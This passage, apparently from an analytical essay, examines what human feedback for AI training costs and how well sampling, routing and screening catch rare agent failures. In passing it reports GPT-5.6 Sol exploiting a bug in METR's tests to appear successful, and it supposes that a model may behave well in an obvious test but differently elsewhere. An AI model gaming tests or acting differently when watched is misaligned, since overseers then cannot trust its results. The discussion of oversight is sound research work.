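| Win rate with human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates compare each trained model with the same model before preference training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Routing did better than labelling everything by hand, which the researchers attribute to leaving out doubtful and noisy pairs.

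A further experiment suggests that choosing the right pairs is only part of the explanation. The full method also repeats each human label several times in the training data and drops many of the AI labels it flags as doubtful. Over five rounds on HH-RLHF, the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without those two steps, the same targeted human labels raised it only to 75.8%. The human labels came from the existing datasets, so the study did not measure how long people took to judge the difficult pairs.

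Other routers add an option between a model's quick answer and human review. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a router that labels items for an online retailer. It estimates whether the model's quick answer is good enough, whether slower step-by-step reasoning would help, or whether both are unreliable, in which case a person decides. Developers can start with a fixed budget for human review and use what reviewers find to improve the prompts, rules and training data.

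These systems treat the person's answer as correct, but the items they send to people are often ambiguous. The paper on the retailer's router acknowledges that human labels can be inconsistent, especially when the rules are subjective. Google's experts rated ads in pairs for a similar reason, which raises k, the number of judgments per item, even as N, the number of items, falls.

In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee a router's accuracy. Their method gives each item an uncertainty score and sets two cut-offs. A fast model labels the items below the lower cut-off, a slower reasoning model labels those in between, and people label those above the higher one. People first label a random sample of items. For each pair of cut-offs, the method uses this sample to estimate the error rate and adds a margin for chance. It then picks the cheapest pair that stays within the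 developer's error limit.

With a 5% error limit, the method averaged 4.0% error on a set of competition mathematics problems and cost 78.5% less than having people label everything. On four other tests, it saved between 46% and 86%. An earlier router that relied on uncertainty without this guarantee exceeded the 5% limit, even after its developers tuned it to meet that limit.

The savings are less certain than the error rates. Zeng and colleagues price a human label at the cost of the longest answer a model could write, rather than using an hourly wage. They also leave out the cost of the random sample that people had to label first. The guarantee depends on that sample because it includes items the model was sure about.

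### Mistakes the model is sure about

Selection and routing rely on a model being less certain when it is wrong, which is often but not always true. LIMA recommended a drug for a neighbour's barking dog in answer to what looked like an ordinary question about pets. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a bug in METR's tests, and a simple check could have counted the run as a success. Neither case would necessarily have been flagged as uncertain.

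If an AI judge makes the same mistake consistently, the pairs it mislabels can look like easy cases. Suppose GPT-4o always prefers the more confident of two answers, whether or not it is right. A reward model trained on its labels will learn that preference and agree with it strongly. *RLTHF* would then rank those pairs among the most reliable, where people check only a small random sample. That sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs out of 100,000.

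Reviewing the hard cases more carefully does not solve the problem. If s is again the share that goes to an expert, the overall failure rate is:

f = s × f_expert + (1 − s) × f_skipped

The expert's reviews measure f_expert, the failure rate among the runs the expert saw, but give no information about f_skipped, the rate among the runs the expert didn't see. In the hypothetical agent budget, an expert reviews 100 of 1,000 runs. Suppose 40 of those 100 are bad. The expert's records would be the same whether the other 900 runs were all sound, for a total of 40 bad runs, or 90 of them were bad, for a total of 130.

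A developer can check the failure rate on the skipped runs without assuming how it depends on the model's confidence only by having people review a random sample of them. Extending the trend from the reviewed runs assumes that the failure rate keeps falling as the model gets more confident, but the developer needs to find out whether the model is in fact rarely wrong when it is sure.

### How many reviews it takes to rule out a rare failure

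Suppose the true failure rate is r and a person reviews n runs chosen at random. If the failures are independent, the chance of finding none is:

(1 − r)^n

A 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − r)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so:

r ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three, and it gives the earlier figure of 3,000 safety tests for a rate of 1 in 1,000. The table uses the earlier invented prices of $2.50 for a five-minute chat judgment and $750 for a five-hour review of an agent run.

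| Failure rate to rule out | Random reviews with no failures | Cost for chat answers | Cost for agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | $150 | $45,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $750 | $225,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $7,500 | $2.25 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $75,000 | $22.5 million |

The last row would take 150,000 hours of expert time, or about 75 people working for a year. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that does a million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day. A developer that, like Zeng and colleagues, can accept errors in 5% of its labels needs far fewer checks.

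These figures assume that the reviewers find no failures and would notice any that occurred. If they find one, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 reviews. If they notice only 60% of failures, ruling out that rate takes 50,000 reviews with none found, at a cost of $37.5 million. Giving reviewers a model's critique might raise that 60%, but a critic with the same blind spots as the agent would not help with the failures that matter here.

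The saving on the agent budget shrinks in the same way. Reviewing the 100 hard runs with AI help costs $37,500. If an expert also reviews 60 of the 900 skipped runs without AI help, that adds $45,000. The total is $82,500, so the saving is about ninefold instead of twentyfold. If all 60 are sound, the developer knows only that there are probably no more than about 45 bad runs among the 900 skipped.

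A developer can review suspicious runs more often than others, as long as every run has some known chance of review, and correct for the difference by giving more weight to runs that had a lower chance. Zeng and colleagues use a correction of this kind. Reviewing suspicious runs more often gives a better estimate when failures are concentrated in those runs, but it does little to rule out failures in runs that nobody has a reason to suspect.

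### Cheaper ways to look for rare failures

Developers who think $22.5 million is an overestimate can reply that nobody has to look for rare failures by reading random runs. One alternative is a targeted stress test, which puts the agent in situations where a failure is more likely. Suppose a certain failure can happen only when the agent has access to passwords, and this is true of a share q of its normal tasks. To rule out an overall rate of r, the developer needs to rule out a rate of r/q within those tasks:

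n ≈ 3q / r

If 1% of tasks involve passwords, reviewing only those tasks cuts the number of reviews needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to 300, and the cost from $22.5 million to $225,000. This works only for failures the developer has thought of, because the 300 reviews provide no evidence about harm in other kinds of tasks. The test situations also have to resemble real ones, since a model that behaves well in an obvious test may behave differently elsewhere.

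The other alternative is automated screening, in which a program or model checks every run and people read only the ones it flags. Suppose a screen catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of sound runs. If it checks 37,500 runs and people find no real failures among the 375 or so it flags, the developer can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The reviews cost about $281,000, one-eightieth of what it would cost to read 30,000 runs.

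The result depends on the 80% being right. Developers can measure it by planting failures in some runs and counting how many the screen catches. If it catches all 60 planted failures of one kind, the rule of three puts its miss rate for that kind below about 5%. But people can only plant failures they can imagine, which may be easier to catch than the ones an agent produces. Checking 37,500 runs won't help find a kind of failure that the screen never catches.

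Screening also needs a lot of runs. A developer can often use runs from its customers' agents, if it has permission to inspect them, but then it learns about failures only after release. If it has to generate the runs itself and each costs $400, as an attempt to replicate a paper in *PaperBench* did, 37,500 runs would cost $15 million in model fees, and human review would be a small part of the total.

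## Does cheaper feedback lower total spending on it?

A developer that achieves the full twentyfold saving on agent runs can spend less on feedback or buy more of it. Developers' spending on feedback has grown quickly, but high spending could mean either that the cost limits them or that they can easily afford it.

### When a lower price raises the bill

Economists measure how buyers respond to a price with its elasticity, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, the quantity bought and the total spending are:

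Q = A × p^(−ε)

S = p × Q = A × p^(1−ε)

Here p is the price of a judgment, Q is the number of judgments, ε is the elasticity of demand, S is total spending, and A sets the overall size of demand. A lower price reduces total spending only if ε is below 1, which economists call inelastic demand. If the price halves and ε is 1.5, the developer buys 2.83 times as many judgments and spends 1.41 times as much.

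| Elasticity, ε | Quantity after the price halves | Spending after the price halves | The $750,000 agent budget after a twentyfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | $168,000 |
| 1 | 2 times | Unchanged | $750,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | $3.35 million |

The elasticity depends on how quickly the returns to feedback fall. In Raghavendra and colleagues' power law, the test score P is a × D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples. Suppose each extra point on the test is worth the same amount, V, to the developer. It should buy examples until the next one is worth exactly its price:

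V × (a/b) × D^(1/b − 1) = p

Solving for D gives an elasticity of b/(b − 1). For grade-school maths, where b is 7.66, the elasticity is about 1.15, so halving the price of examples would raise spending by about 11%. For coding, it is about 1.04, so halving the price would barely change spending.

Unlike a power law, a test score has an upper limit. The curve that Asghari and colleagues fitted to their win rates levels off at 100%. The same calculation gives this curve an elasticity of 1/(1 + b), which is always below 1, so cheaper feedback would lower total spending. The claim that a few examples are enough therefore implies that spending falls as feedback gets cheaper, at least for any one skill.

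However, the last few points of improvement may be worth more than the earlier ones. The blogger willdepue writes in *A Stargate for Data* that a dataset that improves a model by 1% can justify a high price if it turns a system that does 99% of a job into one that does all of it. Developers can also put what they save on one skill toward the next.

### Labelling and the final training run

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zhu and Kang estimated that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models in 2024, and that labelling costs had grown 88-fold since 2023 while computing costs had grown 1.3-fold. They concluded that human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress if these trends continue.

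The labelling total is the combined estimated revenue of firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The computing total is the combined reported cost of training six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. It covers only the final training runs, not earlier experiments or the cost of building data centres.

Developers use most of their research and development (R&D) computing for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share that went to final training runs at three companies.

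| Company | R&D computing, about one year | Share spent on final training runs | Labelling as a multiple of R&D computing, if it cost 3.1 times the final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 0.30 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 0.38 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 0.70 |

The last column is only a rough guide because it applies Zhu and Kang's market-wide ratio to single companies. Even so, labelling costs three times as much as computing when experiments are left out, but well under the full cost of computing when they are included. Including them is fairer, because developers also use human data in experiments and in models they never release.

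The labelling side of the ratio also includes revenue from customers who trained none of the six models, such as makers of self-driving cars, which makes the ratio too high. It leaves out work that developers do with their own staff, which makes the ratio too low. The revenue figures themselves are uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that Scale AI earned about $870 million in 2024, while SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* gives more than $1.4 billion.

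The 88-fold growth figure is less reliable than the ratio. Zhu and Kang attribute the growth largely to Mercor, whose annual revenue reportedly grew from $1 million to $100 million, and they do not expect such rates to continue. But Mercor added only $99 million, about a ninth of Scale AI's revenue, so it could not have multiplied the industry's total by 88. The figure may be an average of the firms' growth rates, which one firm with very little initial revenue can dominate.

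Zhu and Kang also consider MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model whose reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. But MiniMax did not disclose what it paid, and the $100 applies only if people labelled the samples. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, so AI models may have written much of the data. Even $14 million would be about a tenth of MiniMax's spending on R&D computing for a year.

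A buyer's own accounts are better evidence of spending on feedback than sellers' revenue. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which develops the GLM models that the LIMI team fine-tuned, published its costs when it listed in Hong Kong. According to Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blogger's reading of the prospectus, data annotation made up about 6–7% of R&D costs and computing about 70%. If 12.3% of that computing spending went to final training runs, annotation cost about three-quarters as much as those runs, not three times as much.

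The blogger found the annotation share surprisingly low and suggested that Z.ai uses synthetic data, cheap Chinese labour or both. Z.ai's R&D costs rose another 44.9% in 2025. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to staff and computing. However, Z.ai is not at the frontier, and companies behind the frontier can learn from models whose developers have already paid for the feedback.

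### What developers pay now

*Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, The Verge, December 2025) contains the most widely repeated figure for the whole industry, a rough estimate of more than $10 billion for the year, most of it from about five companies. Dzieza and Field warn that no good statistics exist. Their estimate comes from investors and industry insiders, some of whom may gain if the market looks large.

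In 2026, willdepue estimated that spending across data vendors was about $7 billion a year, not counting developers' own efforts. He predicted more than $100 billion a year by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year. The forecast covers purchases of private datasets as well as human feedback. He gives no method for either figure, and he considers labelling firms a good investment.

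Individual firms' revenue is easier to check. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to train and test models, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. These figures come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of the revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products.

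| Spending or revenue | Amount | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laboratories' data spending, 2025 | More than $10 billion | Investors and insiders, in *Feeding the machine* |
| All data vendors, per year | About $7 billion | willdepue, without a method |
| Mercor, first half of 2026 | $614 million | Company documents |
| Mercor, annual rate in mid-2026 | $2 billion | Its chief executive |
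| Handshake's AI training business, annual rate in 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Two people who know its finances |

The chief executive's figure appears in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which also reports that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills. Roughly a third of what customers pay therefore goes to recruitment, management and profit. Handshake, a former job site for college graduates, earned only $5 million to $10 million annually from AI training a year earlier, according to The Information. Some of the newer firms' growth may be business that used to go to Scale AI, which Meta has mostly absorbed, so it may overstate how much the market has grown.

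These sums are large but smaller than spending on computing. OpenAI alone plans to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The 2026 figure is about three to five times the two estimates of the whole industry's data spending.

Laboratories say little about their plans for human data. In a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments. These are simulated settings, such as a copy of a website, in which an agent practises tasks. One billion dollars would be about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* reports for Anthropic's R&D computing. But Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*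 reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If R&D computing grew at that rate, $1 billion would be about 6% of it a year later.

### Why the price of a task follows the price of computing

Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories. Most of those who discussed prices said a single task costs $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks at $20,000. A task consists of a prompt and a grader, which decides whether the agent succeeded. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack about $300,000, though one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

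A developer can use the same task for many attempts. If a $1,000 task serves 320 attempts, the human work costs about $3 per attempt. Paying an expert $750 to judge each attempt would cost $240,000 in total. Where a grader works, feedback has therefore become much cheaper, and developers' spending on tasks has grown. This is consistent with elastic demand, but demand was also rising for other reasons.

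One of those reasons is that each task uses more computing. This argument comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* by Mechanize, which sells training tasks and so has an interest in high prices. Mechanize calculates that at $15 per million output tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4, an attempt of about 100,000 tokens costs $1.50, so 320 attempts at a task cost $480. It expected this cost to rise about fivefold within a year, to $2,400, the figure Barber and Denain quote.

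The argument holds regardless of who makes it. If a developer spends $2,400 on computing for each task, a better task that makes the computing 10% more useful is worth up to $240 more. But how much computing a task uses is uncertain. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thought that an estimate of $10 to $1,000 in computing for a hard software task was 10 to 100 times too low.

Training also uses up tasks. An agent learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that developers might drop a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. As models improve, developers have to buy harder tasks, so the amount of feedback they want at a given price (A in the formula) keeps rising.

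### Scarce or merely affordable

High spending may mean that feedback is scarce and valuable. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that data coverage is now the binding constraint, and that frontier models would be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at software if developers had comparable data. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), makes a similar claim in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, a post announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. He sells that knowledge, so his claim is better evidence of what investors believe than of what models need.

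The same spending may instead mean that developers can easily afford feedback. If a developer spends 6% as much on human data as on computing, it could double its human data by moving 6% of its computing budget. If it chooses not to, it presumably expects the computing to improve its models at least as much.

Feedback's share of the budget doesn't show whether its cost limits alignment, because a cost can be limiting at 6% of the budget and not at 60%. Rising spending doesn't show the elasticity either, because both A and the price have been changing. The hourly price has probably risen as developers moved to more specialised work. *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the head of an elder-care company whose labelling costs had risen 40% in a year because it needed dementia specialists.

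The difficulty of managing experts and controlling quality may also limit feedback more than a lack of money does. Mercor pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, which at an assumed $100 an hour buys 40,000 hours, or the work of about 5,000 full-time people. Foody claims the company has more than five million experts in its network. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and controlling quality is. If so, doubling the budget might bring in many more tasks without many more good ones, and feedback would limit the model even though its cost looked small.

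Telling these readings apart requires comparing the gain from one more dollar of expert feedback with the gain from one more dollar of computing. Suppose a developer has 1,000 tasks that cost $1,000 each and spends $2,400 on computing for each one. With another $100,000, it could buy 29 new tasks, including the computing needed to train on them, or pay for about 4% more attempts at the existing tasks. It could train one model each way and have experts judge both on work that neither was trained on. If the model with the new tasks did better, the cost of feedback would be limiting the developer's progress.

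Zhu and Kang, like Barber and Denain, report prices and totals but not the improvement that each dollar buys. METR made a related dollar-for-dollar comparison between human researchers and AI agents that try to speed up the training of a small language model. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. METR ran agents with budgets of more than $10,000 and estimated horizons between zero and $3,000. Above an agent's horizon, a dollar spent on people bought more improvement.

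METR studied the labour of improving an algorithm, not of judging a model's work, and could measure progress by rerunning the training. When an expert has to judge the result, the comparison itself needs a lot of feedback. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two models that each succeed about half the time, a developer would need about 1,570 judged runs per model. At $750 a run, judging both models would cost about $2.35 million, more than 23 times the $100,000 the developer was deciding how to spend.
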